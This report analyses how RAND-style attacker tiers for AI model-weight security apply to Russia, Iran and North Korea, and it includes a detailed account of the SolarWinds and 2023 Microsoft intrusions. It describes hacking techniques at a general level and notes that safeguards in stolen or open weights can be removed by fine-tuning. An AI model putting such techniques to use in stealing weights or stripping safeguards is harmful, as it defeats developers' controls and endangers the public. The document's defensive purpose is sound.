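# Where Russia, Iran and North Korea fall in attacker-tier frameworks for AI weight security

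## Weight theft and why defenders sort attackers into tiers

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. Companies that build the most advanced models keep these numbers secret, and the frameworks for protecting them sort possible attackers into tiers, from amateurs at the bottom to the most capable states at the top. The leading set of tiers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. It ranks hacking operations by the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind them, and pairs each rank with a level of defence. Russia, Iran and North Korea all hack foreign targets, and all three have more resources than a criminal gang. It is much less clear whether they belong in the same tier as China and the other top programs.

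### What the weights are

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, converts text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and guesses what text comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights, using an enormous body of text, until the guesses become good. The finished weights are stored in a file. In 2024 RAND put the file for a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its day) in the terabytes, small enough to carry on a few disks. RAND still counts the size as a help to the defender, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block.

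Producing a model's weights is expensive. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and these figures exclude most of the spending on talent and infrastructure. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of these costs.

### Why a copy escapes the owner's controls

Ordinary users of a closed model don't have access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log the requests, look for misuse and close accounts. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon.

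Neither protection survives theft for long. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, explains why. Monitoring stops working because the thief runs the model on other machines, so the developer never receives the requests. The refusals are part of the weights and remain in the stolen copy, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples.

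People already have plenty of experience with this second step, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how people strip the safeguards from these open-weight models by fine-tuning them for the harmful use, deleting the code that blocks it, or undoing the earlier safety training. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and the developer cannot force a fix onto them. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen closed weights to carry similar risks, but closed models are on average more capable, and their developers may not have prepared any of the precautions that go with a planned release. One of those precautions, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, works at the level of the weights because the model never learns the material well. Filtering resists harmful fine-tuning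 about ten times better than defences added after training, but the model may also lose some useful abilities.

How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what the thief wants it for. In a race for the best technology, the victim's next model soon overtakes the stolen one, although Nevo thinks the theft could still advance a country that was far behind by years. But if a model can help someone do terrible harm, it can still do so after its maker has released a newer one.

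As of December 2025, there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights, according to Bengio and colleagues. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

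Weight theft also differs from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of requests. RAND includes distillation in its catalogue of attacks because the result can mimic the original. But the copier has to send every request through a channel the victim can in principle watch, and it ends up with an imitation it had to train itself, whereas a thief who takes the weights has the original model.

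### What the thief still needs

RAND says that using stolen weights requires computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. It estimated that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words, with about four tokens to every three words), which works out to under $7 per million words. (RAND's text gives roughly $0.0065 "per word", but that is the cost per thousand words.) These 2024 prices cover only running costs and assume that somebody already owns suitable machines. A file of several terabytes has to sit in the memory of many AI chips at once, so the thief needs a cluster, or the means to rent one under a false name. A state under sanctions might be able to steal the file but not get access to a cluster.

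The architecture is a smaller obstacle. RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights, since many researchers and engineers have to know it and one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weight file, though Nevo says the weights do not always reveal it fully.

Getting a stolen model running and keeping it running also takes people with some knowledge of machine learning. Nevo treats this as minor compared with the effort of producing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study about protecting research secrets, reaches a similar view by comparing stolen weights with stolen training methods. A training method is useful only to an actor with the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, while weights provide a working capability straight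 away, with no further research. If that is right, a country with a weak AI industry has more reason to want weights than training methods.

### How attackers get in

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could steal model weights, in nine categories that range from guessing passwords to taking over the building by military force.

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about before the maker or the public does, so no fix exists when the attacker uses it. RAND expects capable attackers to have several at any time, and Nevo says machine-learning software has unusually many of them.

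An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals or helps others steal. In Nevo's example, a company has 50 employees who can read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one is honest. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker gets in by compromising something the victim uses, such as a software product, a component or a contractor. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, the attackers hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers then picked more than 200 of those organisations for closer attention.

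A state-sponsored group is a hacking team that a government runs, pays or directs. Security companies give these groups nicknames. Nevo attributes the SolarWinds hack to the group called Cozy Bear, which works for Russia's foreign intelligence service.

These terms overlap in practice, which matters for the tiers. A government can bribe or blackmail an insider, or get its own candidate hired. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that states are already seeking access to American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by deceiving companies that hire remote workers. A state that places one employee inside a laboratory bypasses much of its security equipment without needing a zero-day.

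### Secure against whom?

No known set of measures stops every attacker, so an AI company cannot simply aim to be "secure". RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about what would. Some thought the measures RAND recommends against organised crime would be enough against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest operations.

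Each step up in security also adds restrictions, so a company that defends against attackers it will never meet slows its own research for nothing. Developers sell access to their models over the internet, so the weights have to be in constant use on machines that customers can reach. At the highest of its five security levels, RAND would keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies in production use, and would rank security above keeping the service available. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called a cut like that unnecessary or unworkable.

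So the defender needs a threat model, which states the attackers and attacks it means to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what an organisation would probably have to do to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. Attacker tiers specify that capability.

RAND estimates that eight of the 38 attack routes are probably out of reach for everyone up to and including criminal syndicates but feasible for states. A company needs to defend against those eight only if its threat model includes states. It then needs further protections, including some against attackers who read a machine's secrets from its electromagnetic leakage.

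A tier can take account of what an attacker has built up over the years as well as what it spends on a particular attack. RAND thinks that pricing each attack and asking who can afford it is misleading for states in particular. Buying or developing a way into a popular web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that maintains a stock of such tools has already paid for them, and each further use costs it little.

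Tiers have a public use too. General security standards have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own needs, which is reasonable when the organisation bears its own losses. RAND's argument is that a stolen frontier model could harm people far outside the company, so governments and other outsiders need to be able to ask what a company's security would actually stop, and to get an answer in terms that mean the same thing at every company. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. At that level a company can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop government hackers. (It does not take a government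 to get into an AI company at all. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from a small Indian firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in 2026. Reaching the weights is a further step.)

A common scale reduces money, skill, staff and access to one number. RAND acknowledges this simplification and describes its tiers as thresholds along a continuum. A country that is strong in one of these areas and weak in another will fit the scale badly, and this is a problem for at least some of the countries considered here.

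### The states in question

In each of the four countries, the main cyber operations come from intelligence, security or military bodies:

- Russia: the military intelligence service (GRU), the Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) and the Federal Security Service (FSB).
- Iran: the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS).
- North Korea: the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), its main foreign intelligence agency.
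- China: the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the People's Liberation Army, whose Cyberspace Force features in an annex to a report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

American discussion of AI theft is mostly about China. In July 2026, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee about spies and complained that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Other states tend to be mentioned only in passing, as in the title of Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026).

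The phrase "other government hackers" leaves two questions open for anyone writing a threat model. The first is whether all states belong in one class, so that a defence against one works against the rest, and a company that cannot stop China can assume it cannot stop Iran either. The second is whether, if states do differ, a developer can leave out Russia, Iran and North Korea because they are too weak to steal the weights or use them.

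RAND's framework assigns no country to a tier. Its definitions refer to "leading cyber-capable institutions" and "the world's most capable nation-states" without naming them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026. The 2024 study cites figures on American, Chinese and North Korean programs to show the scale of state hacking, and it mentions Iran as a victim of sabotage against its nuclear program. It does not use any of this to rank countries. Any statement that Russia or North Korea is at a certain tier is therefore an inference from what that country's hackers have done.

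## What RAND's operational capacity levels rank

RAND's tiers rank operations, each a single effort against a target, so RAND can leave countries out of them. It calls the tiers operational capacity levels and numbers them from OC1 to OC5. The matching levels of defence, called security levels, run from SL1 to SL5. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full. The layers in the last column are independent barriers that an attacker must get through one after another.

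| Level and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access | Matching defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
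| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider starts with significant access | SL3, two layers |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4, four layers |
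| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources | SL5, eight layers |

### Reading the numbers

The numbers in the table are upper limits, because RAND defines each level as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team described. An operation with 300 people and $50 million is therefore too large for OC4 and falls in OC5, even though it has a twentieth of the OC5 budget. RAND tells readers to pick the level that fits best and adjust for the differences. Readers will need to adjust most at the top, because the budget limit rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The best operations of a state that is strong but not among the very strongest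 could fall anywhere between the OC4 and OC5 limits.

Government backing distinguishes OC4 from OC3 better than budget does. An OC3 team has $1 million for ten people and an OC4 team has $10 million for 100, so both have $100,000 per person, and the OC4 team has to make it last a year. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo says that government-backed attackers can commit crimes with impunity and may be able to intercept traffic on the internet's backbone. They can also call on people who recruit human sources or get into buildings. The OC4 definition lists infrastructure separately from the operation's budget, so the $10 million does not have to pay for building it.

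OC3 covers both criminal gangs and employees who steal from their own company. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher who copies the weights alone belongs in OC3. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the same researcher, the operation may rank as OC4 because it gains the service's staff, money and legal cover.

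### The same hackers at different levels

RAND's examples show that the levels rank individual operations, so the same hackers can appear at different levels. OC1 includes experienced hackers when they try the same crude attack on many targets to see where it works. OC2 includes capable hacking groups when they attack without a particular target, or when the target is a low priority for them. By the same reasoning, a government team that sends a mass phishing email is running a low-level operation, even if its government could assign a thousand people to an attack for a year.

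RAND treats each title in the table as an intuitive example, and the level's definition overrides it. A reader who went by the titles alone might wrongly put every gang in OC3 and every government in OC4 or OC5. A government team of ten with $1 million and a few months to work is close to OC3, apart from any wiretaps or legal protection it gets from the state. A criminal group that assembled 100 specialists for a year would be well past OC3, although it would lack the state resources that OC4 includes.

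RAND also assumes that each level has all the capacities of the levels below it. Under this assumption, an OC4 operation can do whatever a crime syndicate or an insider can do, and an OC5 operation can do all of that and more. This puts the levels in a single order, but it is a simplification, not a finding from studying attackers.

### What the security levels promise

The security levels rank defenses in the same way, and each one requires all the measures of the levels below it. RAND makes weaker claims about protection at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, and an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard operations by leading institutions. RAND says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations. A company that has reached SL4 should therefore still expect some OC4 operations to succeed.

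RAND sets a benchmark for each level, which is a list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum. A company meets much of the SL1 benchmark just by using a modern cloud provider and commercial security products. SL2 mostly requires applying standard good practice everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

From SL3 onwards, the company has to assume that attackers have access or abilities it does not know about, limit the weights to fewer people, and make those people work through software that is hard to copy from. At SL4, it stops trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and it needs security staff who have experience with intelligence agencies. SL5 protection must be equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve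 SL5 and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND's reason is that the stronger attackers have many zero-days and may be years ahead of public knowledge, so the defender has to expect any single barrier to fail.

Some invented figures show what the doubling achieves. If an attacker gets through each layer with probability p, and the layers really are independent, the chance of getting through all k of them is p^k. Suppose the defender wants to keep that chance at 10 percent:

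- With two layers, each one can let the attacker through 32 percent of the time.
- With four layers, the figure is 56 percent.
- With eight layers, it is 75 percent.

Eight layers can therefore give about the same protection against an attacker who beats each layer three times out of four as two layers give against one who beats each layer a third of the time. The calculation doesn't hold if the attacker can bypass layers, either because one stolen password opens several of them or because a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a less protected machine.

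### How the experts scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts to learn what operations of each capacity can do, which it needed to know to decide which defences belong at which level. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, six in government national security jobs and six in the security industry, and the rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. RAND's list of 38 attacks includes those with evidence that someone had carried them out successfully, those that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely to work, and a few for which several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public.

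The experts then rated each attack's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of the five levels. RAND showed them the tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they disagreed with. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Each published score is therefore a rough midpoint of opinion rather than a true average, and some scores may depend on only a few people. RAND overruled the experts where the record contradicted them, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had carried it out several times.

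A score is easy to misread, because RAND attached several conditions to it:

- It estimates the chance that one operation succeeds with the attack. If many operations try, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is higher.
- The victim is an average technology company with SL1 security. (If the attack is aimed at a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company has that defence.)
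- Success means getting closer to the weights, and the attacker may still need other attacks to finish the theft.
- It describes the most capable actor at that level.
- It covers willingness as well as ability. The attacker has to be prepared to go ahead, given the cost and the risk, if stealing the weights requires it.

Two of these conditions make it harder to apply the scores to a particular country. Because a score describes the strongest actor at its level, the OC5 scores exaggerate what a state can do if its best operation only just exceeds OC4. The scores also depend on willingness, which can differ even between governments with similar resources. A low score for an armed break-in or a military takeover of a building, both on RAND's list, could mean that nobody at that level can do it, or that those who can would not take the risk. A government that cares less about getting caught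 might attempt an attack that a richer and more skilful one would avoid.

RAND used the scores to set the security levels, placing a defence against a given attack in the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 for that attack. It then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, because adding up separate defences does not account for how they work together.

### Weaker agreement at the top

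The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, partly because there is more evidence about the lower levels. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year and know that capable companies can usually stop them. Fewer OC3 cases are known, but there are enough for a decent understanding. Above OC3, the uncertainty is "huge". Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone finds them, and RAND warns that an estimate based only on detected operations would be too low.

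How much the experts disagreed also depended on the type of attack. Their opinions varied little on ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords, but a great deal on physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence and ways of reaching isolated networks. Academics study these attacks less, and fewer groups carry them out. RAND reports especially wide disagreement on reading secrets from a machine's physical side effects and on access to zero-days in bulk. For attacks specific to AI systems, most experts agreed that nobody knows very much.

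Professional background may explain part of the split. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted whether measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against state attackers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is because the intelligence veterans know of operations that the others have never seen or because they are used to working where cost is less of a constraint.

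Nevo rejects both extremes in this argument. There are enough examples to rule out the view that standard industry practice stops the most capable states. The view that nothing physically possible would stop them also goes too far, because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted. The range between these views is wide, which makes any claim that a country is at OC4 or OC5 uncertain. Even if analysts knew exactly how many people and how much money a state could commit, they would disagree about what an operation of that size can break into.

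### The scale in 2026

Later work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same five capacity levels to research secrets, using a catalogue of 44 attacks and a new group of 20 experts. In a small change to the scoring, the experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the team combined and converted to the five-point scale. Six of the attacks are new, mainly because a secret can be passed on in conversation and a terabyte file cannot. The attacker definitions did not need to change for research secrets, since they concern only the resources behind an operation.

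*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts RAND's top tier, OC5, which covers top-priority operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion. The tier's description does not name a country. The standard is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force also calls its goal "nation-state-level security", which is looser than the OC5 definition because most state cyber operations fall well short of that tier.

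The draft's main example of a target worth so much spending is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that states would then have strong reasons to acquire the laboratory's models or to stop their rivals from having them. RAND reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that a leading state considers most important, so an AI company faces an OC5 operation only if some state ranks its models that highly. That depends on how valuable the models are as well as on how strong the state is.

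### Ceiling and frequency

Operational capacity levels rank operations rather than countries, and a country could mount a range of operations. Because each level includes the ones below it, the country has a clear ceiling, which is the most capable operation it could direct at a single target. Its frequency is how many operations of a given level it can mount in a year.

Under RAND's definition of OC4, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that for most countries OC4 "is the height of what they can do", while for a few extremely capable ones it is day-to-day work. He compares OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special operations units. A country that manages OC4 operations only a few times a year, with great effort, could therefore share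 a level with top programs that carry them out twice a week and still be far behind them.

RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It is unclear how many of these had 100 people and a budget of $10 million, so the figure cannot confirm RAND's estimate, but it makes an annual total above 100 believable for the largest programs.

A country's ceiling determines the highest security level a defender could need against it. Frequency affects how likely a company is to face one of that country's better operations. Suppose each OC4 operation a country mounts has an independent 2 percent chance of being aimed at a particular AI company. If the country mounts 100 a year, the company has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of facing at least one, compared with about 10 percent if the country mounts five.

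The 2 percent figure is invented, and real governments do not choose targets at random. A country that can run only five such operations could still use one on a frontier model. A low number of operations mostly protects the targets a government wants least, so it offers little reassurance to a company whose product every government wants. It does limit repeat attempts, because a state with few operations has to give up something else to try again, while a state that fails against a laboratory once and has 99 more operations that year can easily return with a different method.

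Neither quantity is easy to observe. If the best operations are also the best hidden, the public record shows only the minimum a country can do. One well-documented OC4 operation is good evidence that a country can reach OC4, but the lack of a known OC5 operation is much weaker evidence that it cannot reach OC5.

RAND cites 2023 testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. On headcount alone, that is enough for 1,750 teams of OC4 size, which suggests that China could run operations of that size often. But a national total doesn't show whether any of those teams has expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

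In explaining OC4, Nevo mentions that both Russia and China have many groups working towards particular goals, such as disabling Ukraine's electrical grid or stealing commercial secrets. These examples describe the bulk of the two countries' activity, which for a particularly capable state means operations that put quantity ahead of quality. They don't establish the highest level either country can reach.

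### Rankings of whole countries

RAND does not rank countries, but the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) does. Its *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) assesses 15 states using a broad, mainly qualitative method. Offensive capability is only one of the seven categories it covers. Others include governance, command and control, and leadership in international cyberspace affairs.

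The institute then sorted the states into three tiers, which HSToday lists in full. Only the United States is in the first. China and Russia are in the second, together with Australia, Canada, France, Israel and the United Kingdom. Iran and North Korea are in the third, with India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia and Vietnam.

These tiers do not correspond to RAND's levels. If only the first tier is OC5, the United States is the only country that can mount an OC5 operation, and an American AI company would face no foreign attacker at that level. But RAND clearly has more than one country in mind, since it refers to the most capable "nation-states" in the plural. If the second tier is also OC5, Canada and Australia are at that level alongside China and Russia, although their overall ranking does not establish that each could assign 1,000 experts to one target for years. If the third tier is OC3,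 North Korean and Iranian intelligence operations are on the same level as those of a large criminal gang.

The main problem is that the institute ranked states on more than their ability to attack. According to a summary by the security company Avertium, the third tier is for states with strengths or potential strengths in some categories and significant weaknesses in others. A country that attacks well but defends itself badly can share that tier with one that has the opposite profile. An AI company worried about theft has little reason to care whether the attacker's own networks are secure or whether its diplomats have influence.

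Avertium's summary also notes that the order within the third tier depends on the criterion. Malaysia would come first on core cyber security, Japan on its potential to move up, and Iran on operational boldness and experience. Of these, boldness and experience are the most relevant to weight theft, and boldness is close to the willingness that RAND included in its scores. Iran's overall tier does not show this advantage. OODA Loop's *Don’t Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* describes the study as well researched and based mostly on publicly accessible information and intuitive analysis. Public information is least helpful for judging a state's most secret operations.

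According to NK News, the institute considered North Korea's offensive operations unsophisticated and held back by a shortage of skilled hackers, but other experts said the ranking underestimated the country. *Mapping North Korean Cyber Strategies* (2022), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the institute recognised strengths in some areas, including offensive operations, even though it placed North Korea in the third tier.

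The institute's reasons for placing North Korea in its tier are more useful here than the tier itself. Low sophistication, if true, would suggest that North Korea can't carry out very advanced operations, while a shortage of skilled people would suggest that it can't carry out operations often. North Korea's known operations can support one of these claims and contradict the other.

Comparisons at the top of the ranking have a similar weakness. The *Financial Times* reported the study under a headline that put China at least a decade behind the United States, and *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (Beecroft, 2021) warned Western governments against taking comfort from it. A country can be ten years behind in overall cyber power and still be able to break into almost any company today. RAND's levels have fixed sizes, so China's place in them depends on whether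 it can assemble an operation that large, not on how far it trails the United States. The institute was itself cautious, judging that American offensive capability is probably the most developed, "although its full potential remains largely undemonstrated" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2021).

Harvard's Belfer Center also takes the country as its unit in *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022). The ranking depends on what its compilers count as national cyber power, a term that a Belfer Center paper acknowledges has no generally agreed definition. The same paper notes that offensive cyber tools are cheaper than traditional ones and harder to track, so smaller countries can be more capable in offence than their national strength suggests. It adds that the overall trend has still favoured countries that were already powerful. A low rank is therefore some evidence of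 weaker capability, but it is too indirect to show what one well-funded team could do.

Calling a country "second tier" is unclear unless the scale is named, because the frameworks number their tiers differently. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London uses three tiers and puts the strongest country in the first. RAND uses five and puts the strongest operations in the fifth. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, used six in 2013.

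No conversion table could fix this, because a defender needs to know the size of the largest operation a country could direct at one company and the number of such operations it could run in a year, and the country's rank includes neither. Evidence about both has to come from the country's past hacking operations: how many people each one seems to have needed, how long it lasted, whether it used zero-days or human agents, and how many others were under way at the same time.

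## Where Russia falls on the RAND scale

The SolarWinds operation is good evidence about the upper limit of Russia's capabilities, because the company, its customers and the US government investigated it and published their findings. The hackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management program. It took some time to agree on who they were. In January 2021 CISA (2021), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and its partners said only that they were "likely Russian in origin". A month later, at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and none pointed elsewhere. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds had hired, could neither confirm nor contradict the Russian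 link. Nevo, in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, blames Cozy Bear, which Microsoft says the American and British governments identify as the SVR.

### How many organisations the hackers entered

Published counts of the victims range from about 60 to 18,000, mostly because they count different things:

- Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected update, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. Some never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers.
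- Kevin Mandia, head of the security company FireEye, which discovered the backdoor, told the senators that it had compromised over 17,000 companies. He compared this stage to opening a window without yet going into the house.
- Early reports put the number of organisations that the hackers actually entered at more than 250, according to SecurityWeek. Nevo's figure of more than 200 is close to this.
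- The White House later counted at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, as reported by Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*.
- SolarWinds estimated that the hackers had used the backdoor to enter fewer than 100 customers. It based this on a sample of records showing which servers had contacted them.
- Microsoft could identify about 60 victims, but it saw the attack only where the hackers had reached a customer's cloud services.

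The best figure is probably about 100, or 0.6 percent of the downloads. SolarWinds has an interest in a low number, but its estimate is close to the government's. The gap may come from victims who did not use SolarWinds software, since the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, said investigators had found some.

### SolarWinds against the OC4 and OC5 criteria

RAND's OC4 limits are 100 people, a year and $10 million. For OC5 they are 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

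Smith testified that Microsoft had analysed all the engineering steps it had seen and concluded that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the operation. That would put it at the OC5 limit. Errata Security (2021), a blog by an experienced hacker and programmer, replied that the real number was probably below 100, which would fit OC4. According to the blog, Microsoft had worked out how many of its own engineers it would need to reproduce the attack, and reproducing something takes about ten times as much work as creating it. The hackers didn't have to meet a specification, so they could write whatever code their people were able to write and follow up whichever attempts worked.

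The blog is right that the effort needed to copy an attack is a poor guide to the effort needed to invent it, and Microsoft, as a victim, had a reason to make its attacker sound formidable. But the tenfold ratio is only a rule of thumb. The author supports it with his own programming experience and the prices that large companies pay for start-ups, which can't establish that the team was smaller than 100. Nevo says that a person controlled each intrusion by hand, so the hackers had to staff about 100 intrusions, though perhaps not all at once. Even a team of 150 would exceed the OC4 limit.

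Leaving aside the shared work on the backdoor, 1,000 people divided among 100 victims is ten people per victim. RAND's levels describe an effort against a single target, so SolarWinds is evidence of how many people the SVR could assemble, but it doesn't show that the SVR has ever assigned them all to one company.

The operation lasted longer than OC4 allows. SolarWinds found that the hackers had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they put harmless code into Orion to test their method, so they were inside by January 2019. The infected updates went out between March and June 2020, and FireEye found the backdoor in December, so the operation lasted almost two years. According to CyberScoop, the White House said the compromise took the hackers "months to plan and execute", which fits this timeline if it refers only to installing the backdoor. Nevo's estimate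 of 14 months of undetected access probably starts from the October 2019 test. Customers had the backdoor for about nine months at most before FireEye found it.

The operation's budget is unknown, but at OC4's rate of $100,000 per person per year, 50 people working for two years would cost roughly $10 million, the OC4 limit. Over the same period, 1,000 people would cost $200 million, a fifth of the OC5 limit. Russian salaries may be lower, and staff shared between several operations would cost each operation less. So the operation could have stayed within the OC4 budget, but only if the team was small or its staff cost well below OC4's rate.

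The hackers' infrastructure was good, though much of what is known about it would not require a state. Kurtz testified that they used separate internet addresses to control the backdoor at each victim, which made it harder for investigators to use one victim to find others. Senator Marco Rubio said that part of the infrastructure belonged to Amazon. The hackers also used a purpose-built tool, which SolarWinds calls Sunspot, to insert the backdoor while the company's systems were automatically building Orion from its source code, so the stored source code did not change.

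The hackers seem to have started with no access. SolarWinds thinks they most likely got in by exploiting a zero-day in another company's product, guessing passwords, or deceiving an employee. None of these methods needs the access built up over decades that RAND includes in OC5. But once they were inside SolarWinds, they had a possible way into thousands of other networks. At FireEye, they first stole the keys and tokens that the company used to identify its staff, and could then log in as employees.

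RAND's OC5 team also has expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and the evidence that the SolarWinds hackers had this is mixed. Mandia described their tampering with the build process as unique, and SolarWinds called Sunspot novel. But the hackers moved from victims' own servers into their cloud accounts by forging proof of identity, a method that Kurtz said had been public since 2017. Errata Security contrasts the operation with Stuxnet, the program that crossed onto an isolated network to sabotage uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet had one target and a very narrow way of reaching it, while the SolarWinds hackers steadily exploited lucky results over several years. A thief who wants one laboratory's weights also has a single target, so the hackers' success against 100 organisations out of 18,000 overstates the chance of success against that laboratory.

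The SolarWinds hackers' apparent concern for stealth also suggests that this was not a routine operation. Nevo says the groups behind ordinary OC4 operations care mainly about their goal and can tolerate getting caught. Mandia thought the SolarWinds hackers cared more about staying hidden than about completing the mission, and said they vanished whenever a defender could detect them.

SolarWinds therefore ranks at least near the top of OC4. It exceeded the OC4 limits on time and probably on people, which puts it in the lower part of OC5 by RAND's definitions. It used well under the full OC5 allowance.

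### How the same group got into Microsoft

Three years after FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor, the group behind it broke into Microsoft by guessing a password. Microsoft (2024) says the attack began in late November 2023 with a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The hackers kept this one small, with only a few attempts on a limited number of accounts, and routed it through home internet connections so that the traffic looked like that of ordinary users. They got into an old test account that did not require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password.

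The next step took more knowledge. The hackers found an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. They created new applications and used the old one to give them access to employees' mailboxes. By the time Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, the hackers had copied emails and attachments from senior leaders and from cybersecurity and legal staff. At first, they seem to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

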